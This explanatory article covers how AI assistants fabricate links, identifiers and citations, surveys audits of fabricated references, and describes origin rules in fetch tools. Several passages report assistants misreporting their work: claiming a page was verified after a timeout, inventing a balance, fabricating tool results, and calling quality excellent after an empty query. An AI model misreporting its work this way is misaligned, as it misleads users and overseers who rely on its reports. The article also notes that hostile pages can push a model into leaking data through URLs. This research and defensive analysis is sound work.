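# Grounding an assistant's links, identifiers and claims of success in real system records

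## How assistants produce links, identifiers and reports of their work

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, a statistical model of text that produces answers one small piece at a time. Much of what an assistant writes can be useful even if it is only roughly right, but a link, citation, order number or software package name must refer to something that exists. Models sometimes produce fabricated references, which name things that never existed. They also sometimes report a false success, claiming that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not.

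An artefact is a concrete item such as a page address, a record number, a test result or a log entry. Grounding means tying part of an answer to an artefact. One way to do this is to leave the model unchanged and change the software around it, so that artefacts can enter an answer only if a real system returned or stored them.

### Writing from memory

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how software converts a request to OpenAI's programming assistant Codex into tokens, the model produces new tokens from them, and software converts those back into text. The model produces one token per pass. In each pass, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software then picks one of the more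 likely tokens and adds it to the end of the text, and the next pass begins from there.

The probabilities depend on numerical weights that developers set during training, mostly by making the model predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. A model that writes "from memory" is relying on these weights. They contain no list of web pages or publications, and no step in the cycle involves looking one up.

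Suppose a user asks a model with no search tool for the address of a newspaper article on tidal power. Addresses at that newspaper consist of the site's name, a section, a date and some words from the headline. The model gets the site's name right because the name appears thousands of times in the training text, and the section is easy to guess. The weights may hold little or no information about the date and the headline words, but the model still has to produce some token next, so it fills those places with tokens that fit. The result looks like the newspaper's other addresses, but the page may not exist.

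Longer links and identifiers are more likely to contain a mistake. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If an address has twelve tokens and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.95 every time, the chance of writing the whole address correctly is $0.95^{12}$, or about 0.54. An address with one wrong character leads nowhere or to a different page, unlike a sentence, which usually keeps its meaning when one word is unexpected.

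Wrong citations show signs of this process. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of several models, found that most false references closely resembled a real publication, which suggests that the models partly recalled it and reconstructed the rest incorrectly. Outright invention was much rarer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular assistants, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The assistants gave three different titles, all wrong but plausible for a computer scientist (one was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning"). They also named three different universities and three different years, and none of the years was correct.

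### Why models guess

Any of those assistants could have answered "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the guessing to two causes, one in the first stage of training and one in the tests by which developers judge the result. (Hallucination is the field's word for a confident, plausible falsehood.)

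Next-token prediction produces wrong answers even if the training text contains no errors. The proof compares writing with sorting. Take valid statements and random errors in equal parts, and use the model's own probabilities to tell them apart. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the rate at which the model writes errors, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}$ the rate at which it sorts wrongly, $|V|$ and $|E|$ the numbers of valid statements and possible errors, and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration that this kind of training tends to keep small. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern. In a simplified setting, a model fresh from this stage errs at least about as often as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text: if a fifth of the birthdays appear only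 once, it should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely miss them. Most links and record numbers are more like birthdays.

Later training reduces these errors, but developers choose among models by their scores, and the usual score is accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost $L$ points, guessing would be better only when $p - (1-p)L > 0$, that is, when $p > L/(1+L)$. The threshold is a half for a penalty of one point and three quarters for a penalty of three. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined reward guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores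 slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

### The software around the model

A model can also draw on the text in its context window, which is the text it takes in on one pass. The window has a maximum length in tokens, and the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the model's output must all fit within it. In retrieval, software searches a collection, such as the web or a company's files, and copies the best-matching passages and their addresses into the context. An address in the context then becomes a very likely continuation after words such as "the article is at". However, the model still writes the address token by token and can write a different one.

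Tool calls extend the idea to actions and live data. A tool is a function that ordinary software can run: a search, a database query, a publishing command. The model requests one by writing a structured message with the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The runtime, the ordinary software around the model (also called the harness), carries out the request, keeps the logs and puts the result into the context.

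Take an assistant at a company with its own website. A user asks it to publish a report on tidal power, with sources, and to send back the link. The work runs through the same five steps that OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out for a weather query:

1. The runtime sends the model the user's message together with a list of tools. One of them is `publish_page`, which takes a title and a body.
2. The model writes a request: the name `publish_page`, the title, and the text of the report with its sources. Nothing has happened on the website yet.
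3. The runtime reads the request and runs the publishing function. The website stores the page and issues a number for it.
4. The runtime adds the result to the context, labelled with the request that it answers: page number 48213, an address ending in `/r/48213-q7xm`, and the status `published`.
5. The runtime calls the model again with everything so far, and the model writes its reply to the user.

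Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write this sequence as three functions. The model first chooses a tool $\tau$ and writes a call $c$, based on the question $q$, the developer's instructions $s$ and the available tools. The tool then returns a result $z = \tau(c)$. Finally, the model produces the answer $y$ from $q$, $s$, $c$ and $z$. Only the second function lies outside the model, so the model determines the call and the answer but not the result. It can reach the website or the runtime's log only through a call. The developer decides which tools exist and can force a particular call, but by default the model decides whether to make one.

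An invented identifier can therefore enter at step 2 as well as at step 5. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case from a manufacturing system in which a user asked about quality problems at the bonding station. The model filled in the identifier BOND-1, which belonged to no station, so the database correctly returned no rows. The assistant then reported that quality at the bonding station was excellent.

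Identifiers that the model has to copy from one call to the next have the same weakness. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, a server that keeps a shopping basket returns a basket number, and the model has to write that number into every later call. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a number that the model can see and pass along worked better than state hidden in the connection. OpenAI advises developers to pass identifiers in code instead where they can. If the application already knows which order the user means, code should supply the order number, and the tool should have no parameter for it.

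The runtime can also introduce errors. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) documents software that altered tool calls without notice before they reached the program. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes tools that worked correctly but printed output that omitted a search limit or a cap on the number of results.

### From the result to the reply

Step 5 can introduce errors even when the result is correct. The page number and address are now in the context, but the model generates the reply the same way it generates any other text, so it can miscopy the result, embellish it or ignore it.

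A language model copies text by predicting it, just as it produces any other text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy long strings of two symbols, and the models often failed on strings well within their context windows. The researchers conjecture that a model finds its place by looking for an earlier stretch that resembles what it has just written, then continues as that stretch did. In a repetitive string, several stretches match, so the model can lose its place. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) is consistent with this conjecture, since the leading models tested there copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones. A model can therefore probably copy a short random ending such as `q7xm` easily, but seems more likely to make mistakes in a table of forty record numbers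 that differ in one digit.

An assistant embellishes a result when it adds something the result never contained. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that replies "I verified the page" after the browser times out. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, an account tool returns unreadable characters where the balance should be, and the assistant states a balance of $4,182.30.

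*ToolFailBench* (2026) detects ignored results by using tools that return a value different from the one a model has probably memorised. If the answer contains the memorised value, the model ignored the tool result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem in assistants operating a geochemistry simulator that produces very long reports. The runtime either pasted the report into the context, cut to a fixed length, or supplied a table of contents from which the assistant chose what to read. Assistants given the table of contents computed the correct value about as often as those given the shortened report, but gave it as their answer less often.

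A reply can also skip steps 2 to 4. Tool results reach the model as text, and the model can write text that looks like a tool result. *AgentAM* (2026) tested an assistant for metal 3D printing by removing its tools and asking it the usual questions. The model never said that the tools were missing, and in some runs it made up a tool result, including a "spatter index" and a confidence interval for it. Its standing instructions required it to use a tool for every quantitative answer, which probably encouraged the imitation.

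Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, attributes much of the problem to the runtime. The runtime Gurram tested let a model write a tool request and a final answer in a single pass, then accepted the answer without running the request. A runtime that stops the model at the request and waits for the result prevents this, though the model can still answer without requesting anything.

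### What the reply could invent

Suppose the assistant in the publishing example answers, "Your report is live as page 48213, at the address below. I published it at 14:05 with all six sources, checked that every link works, and made it visible to your whole team." The assistant could have invented almost every part of this answer. For each part, some record could supply the true value or show that there is none.

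| Part of the reply | Record that could supply it |
|---|---|
| Page number | Result of the publishing call |
| Address | Result of the publishing call |
| "Is live" | Status in that result |
| Time of publication | Runtime's log of the call |
| Number of sources | Source list in the stored page |
| Title, author, date and address of each source | Search results and pages retrieved during the work |
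| What each source contributes to the report | Text of that source |
| "Checked that every link works" | Log of requests to those addresses |
| "Visible to your whole team" | Access settings of the page |

The publishing call returned only the first three. The last two rows are easy to miss because they contain no number or link for a reader to check. If the publication had failed, the reason for the failure would also belong on the list, because Sethi and colleagues count it as a misreport when an assistant blames an invented policy or permission for a failure caused by a broken tool.

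### Grounding and knowledge

Part of an answer is grounded if it depends on an artefact and not on what the model predicts. One can test this by changing the artefact. If the website had returned an address ending in `zz04`, the address in a grounded reply would end in `zz04` too. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the reply after a function call as a "grounded final answer", which is true only if the reply reports the function's output. A reply can also be only partly grounded, for example if it gives a correct address but invents a claim that the links were checked.

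Grounding is different from making the model know more. A larger model, or one with newer training text, is more likely to get facts right when the text repeats them. But no training text contains a page number that a database issued a second ago, so the model can get such values only through a tool. A model can also pass on the correct address of a page about tidal power without understanding the subject well, and a good understanding doesn't stop it from making the address up.

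OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered by a model of any size, but that a model can abstain. Grounding provides a definite condition for abstaining. If the publishing tool returned no address, the runtime can leave the link blank.

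## Kinds of fabricated reference and how often they occur

A reference can be wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one kind often misses another. The simplest kind is an invented string, such as the made-up web address for the newspaper article on tidal power or the station identifier BOND-1. Anyone can try the web address, but finding out that BOND-1 doesn't exist requires access to the factory's database. If the publishing assistant writes 48231 instead of 48213, the link may open another person's report. Invented package names and login addresses are more dangerous because an attacker can register them.

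Models also invent whole court decisions and papers. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief that cited many decisions ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings, lists ten invented decisions in that brief. Invented papers can look just as ordinary. One example in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) has a sensible title about single-session interventions for mental health, three real psychologists as authors, a real journal and a plausible page range. Its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, begins like the journal's other DOIs but leads to nothing.

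A reference to a real paper can have the wrong identifier. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health, with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references matched no publication. Of the real references, 45% contained errors, often an incorrect or invalid DOI. A reader who only follows the DOI might conclude that the paper doesn't exist.

The opposite mistake is possible when a reference blends several real publications. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls this a chimeric reference, in which every part is plausible and some parts are real, but the publication they describe does not exist. One survey paper cited Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, with the correct identifier but an invented author list and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. The identifier leads to a real paper, so checking it seems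 to confirm the reference.

Researchers differ in how often they class fabricated references as blends. İlter classed nine of thirteen as chimeric. Samar Ansari studied 100 fabricated citations from papers at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference and classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted. Part of the difference may come from how hard each researcher looked for a real source behind the fragments.

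Quotations can be invented even when the source is real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware fee dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. That turned the invented quotations into misattributed references, which cite a real source for something it does not contain.

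A stale link points to a real page that its owner has since moved or deleted. Links in human writing go stale too. By 2014, more than 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the material originally cited. Stale and invented links look the same to a reader, but they need different remedies. A fresher search index reduces stale links but doesn't stop the model from making up addresses.

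### Separating stale links from invented ones

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to distinguish stale addresses from invented, or "hallucinated", ones. Their software requested each address that an AI system had cited. They classed an address as "non-resolving" if the connection failed or the server returned any error except 403 ("forbidden"), which publishers often send to automated visitors. They then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of past copies of web pages. They counted the address as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none.

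The main comparison covers ten systems answering 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight are search-augmented models, which search the web and then answer. The other two are deep research agents, which search and read over many steps and write a long report.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | No archived copy | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
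| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
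| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not resolve, and between 3% and 13% had no record in the archive. Rao and colleagues give the number of addresses as 53,090, but the ten systems' counts add up to only 23,269. The larger total probably includes systems they excluded from the analysis. They excluded three because every address was classified as invented, which suggested that those systems had not searched the web. The range of 3% to 13% therefore covers only systems that seemed to be searching.

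The two deep research agents had a pooled rate of untraceable links of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Most of that gap comes from Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the pooled addresses. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than most of the search-augmented models. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per question, so a typical report contained about 15 untraceable links. OpenAI's cited about 41, of which one or two were untraceable. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to citing addresses it has visited, but they could not examine how either product works internally.

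The four systems with no stale links are the most informative. A search index includes some pages that have disappeared since it recorded them, so a system that copies addresses from search results should cite a few dead pages, many of which should have a copy in the archive. The four systems had about 109 dead links between them. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of about 15%, about 16 of these would have been stale, but none were. An unusually fresh index could also explain this, but then the dead addresses would not have come from that index either. The models probably wrote them from memory or garbled a search result. We can't tell from this whether the models copied or remembered the more than 90% of addresses that worked.

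### Which way the errors run

Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds. Whether that is right depends on two errors that pull in opposite directions. If $h$ is the true share of invented addresses, the measured share is

$$\hat{h} = h - m + f,$$

where $m$ is the share of all addresses that are invented but that the test misses, and $f$ the share that are real but that it counts as invented. The measured rate is a lower bound only if $m$ is at least as large as $f$.

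The test doesn't detect an invented address if it loads. Some websites redirect unknown addresses to the home page, or show a "page not found" message while the server reports success. If the archive has saved such a page, the address counts as stale. An invented address on a publisher's site may also return error 403, which removes it from the count. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of addresses that had returned error 403 in a real browser and judged 99.7% not dead. But 84% of the sample still led to a paywall or a block on automated visitors, which shows that the website works, not that the particular page exists.

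In the other direction, a real page counts as invented if it disappeared before the archive copied it, or if it is live but has no archived copy and its server was refusing requests at the time. In the same browser test, almost every address that had returned "too many requests" worked, as did about half of those where the connection had failed, counting pages behind a block. The method applied to the ten systems counts both kinds of failure as non-resolving. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that pages the archive never visited inflate the invented share, but they measured neither $m$ nor $f$. The rates are better read as estimates that could be too high or too low.

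Their second dataset is larger but less informative about invented addresses. It contains 168,021 addresses from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% did not resolve, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These addresses came from the search tools' own records, not from the models' text, so the failures come mostly from the web, the search index and the checking software. They still provide a useful baseline. The failure rate was 4% to 9%, depending on the system, which is close to the 5% to 9% for the search-augmented models in the table.

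All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on deep research. More than 94% of the strongest models' links worked, but far fewer of their citations were factually accurate. That share of working links is higher than for either deep research agent in the table, though the questions and the definition of a working link may differ. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter version of the archive test, consulting the archive only when a server explicitly reports that a page does not exist. It describes addresses with no archived copy as probably invented.

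The number of pages that software fails to fetch is a particularly poor guide to how many addresses are invented. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 396,670 different addresses from ten search-augmented models and could retrieve only 58.3% of them while obeying websites' rules for automated visitors. The other 41.7% should not all be treated as invented, because those rules can block access to real pages.

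Search still makes a large difference. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier medical study in which only 40% to 70% of the addresses from models without web access were valid. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools for academic papers. None was invented, though some had a wrong year or another small error. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if the references come from an index rather than from the model.

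### What reaches published papers

An author can catch an invented reference before publication, so the rate in published papers is much lower than in raw model output. Two audits from May 2026, each covering about 2.5 million papers, measured the rate in published papers. They used quite different methods to determine that a reference did not exist.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in three archives of preprints and working papers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in a sample from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and found matches for 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

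Some real references fail such a search because their titles contain errors or the databases don't cover the journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the unmatched share before language models were widely used as the normal error rate, and counted only the excess above it instead of judging individual references. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Their estimate of 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued until December.

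The subtraction removes errors that stay constant, but not the effects of other changes after 2022. Two findings support the link to AI. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references ($r = 0.44$). The method also misses fabricated references that combine a real title with invented authors. It can miss an invented title that several papers have already cited, because Zhao and colleagues accepted consistent citations in Google Scholar as evidence that a work exists.

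Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the second audit in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software fetched the record for each DOI or PubMed number and compared it with the reference as printed. If the two differed, it searched for the paper in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated if the paper was missing from all four, and as an ordinary reference error if the paper was real but the identifier was wrong. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was probably not fabricated.

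Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some papers contain several fabricated references, so the share of affected papers is lower. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts it at one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz and colleagues note that commercial producers of fake papers and changes in what the library indexes may account for part of the rise.

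The two audits' results differ more than their similar headlines suggest. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for PubMed Central is about twenty times higher. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two and notes that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number. Their count therefore omits invented papers with no identifier, which is probably the main reason for the gap. The higher estimate may also include some real works that are hard to find. Both audits show a steep rise in fabricated references, but the rate itself is much less certain.

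İlter's work shows that such measurements can be badly wrong. The first version, in January 2026, reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be found. The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces corrupted identifiers and fragments of tables looked like citations. İlter then read the references from the papers' source files, checked doubtful ones by hand, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. Zhao and colleagues also read some papers from PDFs, but their subtraction should remove such errors if they are equally common every year.

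Automatic matching also missed most of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's sample. The software flagged only five as suspicious. It counted the other eight as partial matches because their titles were similar to real ones.

Smaller audits with manual checks also suggest that fabricated references are becoming more common. In *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026) found eight fabricated references among 127,063 in papers from 2023. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 computational linguistics papers by title and checked each suspicious reference by hand. The share of papers with at least one untraceable reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Naddaf and Quill's team checked the 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications from 2025 and found that 65 cited something that did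 not seem to exist. If 65 in every 4,000 scholarly publications from that year had the same problem, the total would exceed 110,000.

Existing safeguards catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the suspected fabrications. According to Tay, authors now face a one-year ban from arXiv if there is clear evidence that they did not check AI-generated content, including invented references.

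### Court filings

Courts provide a different kind of evidence, because a judge or an opposing lawyer usually looks up the cited decisions. Charlotin's database includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented sources. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve lawyers. A separate British count by the barrister Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

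Courts sometimes cite invented decisions in their own orders. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as parties using AI in *Payne v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided in May 2026, and records two fabricated and two misrepresented authorities. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Some other entries name specialist legal research products, such as CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé, so the problem is not limited to general chatbots.

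The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, but part of the decline may come from a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if Charlotin dates cases by decision. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database contained only 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin would then have added more than 200 older cases later, and the counts for the most recent quarters may grow in the same way.

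## What it means for a reference to be verified

When people call a reference "verified", they may mean only that the link loads, or that they have read the page and found the claim in it. It helps to separate four questions:

- Origin: where did the string come from? The origin is sound if a permitted artefact, such as a search result or a database record, contained the string and the answer took it from there.
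- Existence: does the string name something that exists, such as a page that loads or a record in the database?
- Identity: is that thing the one the answer describes, with the same title, author, date or record number?
- Support: does it contain what the answer cites it for?

A reference can pass one check and fail the next. A search can return a stale link, so a reference with a sound origin can fail on existence. A miscopied page number may lead to a real report by somebody else, so the reference fails on identity. Even the right page may not contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, every link that GPT-5.4 cited worked, and 93.7% of its citations led to a page on the claim's topic, which is a looser test than identity. Only 47.7% led to a page that backed the claim.

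Numbers often fail verification because they measure something other than what the text claims. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims by hand in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A test that only checked whether the number occurred somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

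Matching strings is also an imperfect test of origin, because a match shows that an artefact contains the string, not that the answer's string came from there. If an agent's files contain $m$ of the $k$ equally likely values that a number could plausibly take, an invented number matches by luck with probability $m/k$. With 600 different three-digit scores in the files, the probability is 600 in 1,000. The random ending `q7xm` in the publishing example has four letters or digits, so a guess has about one chance in 1.7 million ($36^4$) of matching it. The test therefore works well for long addresses but badly for short numbers.

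### References recalled from memory

A reference can also fail on origin alone. Suppose a user asks a model with no search tool for the English Wikipedia article on tidal power. The address consists of the site's name and the article's title, so the model writes it correctly. The page exists, it is the article the user wanted, and it supports an ordinary statement about tidal power. But the address came from the model's weights, not an artefact.

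Under a strict origin rule, the assistant may not give that address. The main argument for the rule is that ordinary software can enforce it without opening the page or understanding the claim. The runtime keeps a set $A$ of all the addresses that permitted sources have returned, and it accepts a reference $r$ only if $r \in A$. The text alone doesn't reliably show whether an address was recalled correctly or invented, so a rule that allowed correctly recalled addresses would need some other way to exclude invented ones.

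Software can apply the same test to whole sentences. *TRACER* (2026) instructs an agent to attach a verbatim fragment of tool output to each sentence it writes and to label how the sentence relates to the fragment, for example as a quotation, a compression or an inference. A program can confirm that the fragment came from the tool, but deciding whether an inference follows from it takes judgement.

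The argument against a strict rule is that it discards correct knowledge. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports that assistants mostly cite addresses from their searches, but that the addresses they supply from memory tend to belong to higher-ranked websites. A strict rule would remove those links, although the ranking applies to whole websites and doesn't show that the particular pages exist. The rule also makes the assistant dependent on its search tool. If the index lacks the best source, the assistant can't cite it and may cite a worse one instead.

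Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar problem with numbers. Their checker requires the right source as well as the right value, so it is stricter than an origin rule. It certified 85 claims, and human annotators judged 78 of them traceable to the agent's files. But the annotators also found most of the uncertified claims traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so treating "not verified" as "false" would have discarded more good numbers than bad ones.

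For links, the loss is smaller than it looks, because the rule removes the reference and leaves the statement. An assistant can still explain how a tidal barrage works without linking to anything. It can also recover most of the lost references by searching for a title or author it remembers and taking the address from the search result. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a case where a user asks for the README file of a named code repository without giving its address, and Claude searches for the file, then opens the result.

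With this method, confirming a correct recollection takes one extra search. An invented title may still produce results, because search engines return the closest matches they have. A person or program must therefore compare each result's title, authors and year with what the model recalled, or a real but wrong paper will replace the invented one. Requesting a recalled address directly is a weaker check, since an invented address may still load.

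### The restriction in Anthropic's web fetch tool

Anthropic already enforces an origin rule in its web fetch tool, which retrieves web pages and PDF files for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, the tool opens an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

- a message from the user;
- a result from a tool that the developer's own software runs;
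- an earlier web search or web fetch result.

An address does not count as verified if it appears only in Claude's own output, in the developer's standing instructions, or in results from most other tools that Anthropic runs, such as code execution. If Claude requests such an address, the tool returns the error `url_not_in_prior_context` and Claude carries on without the page. Developers can use the `url_sources` setting to switch off any of the three permitted sources or to restrict tool results to named tools.

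That setting closes a gap in the default rule. Suppose Claude writes a short program that prints an invented address, and the developer's software runs it. The address comes back in a tool result, and the fetch tool then accepts it by default. An error message that quotes Claude's input can have the same effect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends recording the whole chain from a value's source through the tool call to its later uses. With such a record, the runtime could trace the address back to text that Claude wrote.

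Claude Managed Agents, a service on which developers run longer tasks, accepts addresses from fewer sources. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that since October 7, 2026, its fetch tool has also ignored addresses that appear only in attached documents or in the output of tools that run commands, read files or connect through the Model Context Protocol.

According to the English documentation, "Claude is not allowed to dynamically construct URLs." Anthropic says the rule is meant to limit data leaks, not to prevent fabricated references. A URL can carry private information to whoever runs the website, and a hostile page may contain text meant to make a model write such a URL. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, considers this ban the part of the rule that protects most against such leaks.

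The rule governs only what Claude may open. Claude can't fetch an invented address for the newspaper article on tidal power, but it can still print that address in its reply. To cover the reply as well, a developer could run the same test on the finished text, or accept citations only to pages that the tool has opened.

OpenAI uses a different rule against the same kind of leak. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler collects public pages and has no access to users' conversations. For any other address, OpenAI's software prompts the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning.

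OpenAI's rule tests whether an address has existed in public, and Anthropic's tests where it came from in the conversation, so the two can give opposite results. The recalled Wikipedia address would probably pass OpenAI's test, but it fails Anthropic's unless a search or the user supplied it. A link to a private document that a company's own search tool returned would pass Anthropic's default test and probably fail OpenAI's.

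### Hard cases

In the following cases, a yes or no on whether a reference is grounded leaves out information. The table shows which of the four questions are answered in each case before any further check.

| Case | Origin | Existence | Identity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address built by a known rule from a real identifier | Sound if code builds it | Likely | As good as the identifier's | Open |
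| Link the user pasted | Sound | Open | Open | Open |
| Link in a retrieved page that nobody opened | Sound | Open | Link text only | Open |
| Address in a second model's summary | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Value carried over from an earlier session | Sound if the runtime stored its source | True when stored | True when stored | Open |
| Search snippet for a page nobody read | Sound | True when indexed | Title and site only | Only what the snippet contains |

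Putting the DOI system's address in front of a DOI turns it into a web address. If code does this, the result depends only on an identifier from a record and a rule the developer chose, so it seems reasonable to call its origin sound. If the model does it, the runtime can repeat the step and compare the results. But the rule has to determine the whole address. Nobody could work out the ending `q7xm` from the page number 48213, for example.

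Some rules produce links to pages that a website creates only on request. An OpenAI help page describes links that ChatGPT builds, such as a car search that includes the user's city. A crawler can't have recorded every possible search, so its records provide little evidence of whether such a link works. The link also reveals the user's city to the car site, which is why ChatGPT asks the user to approve some links.

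A pasted link did not come from the model, but the user may have mistyped it or copied it from another assistant that made it up. The link may not even come from the user, because, as Willison points out, applications often insert untrusted text into the part of the request labelled as the user's message. A useful record of origin would therefore distinguish what the user typed from what the application added.

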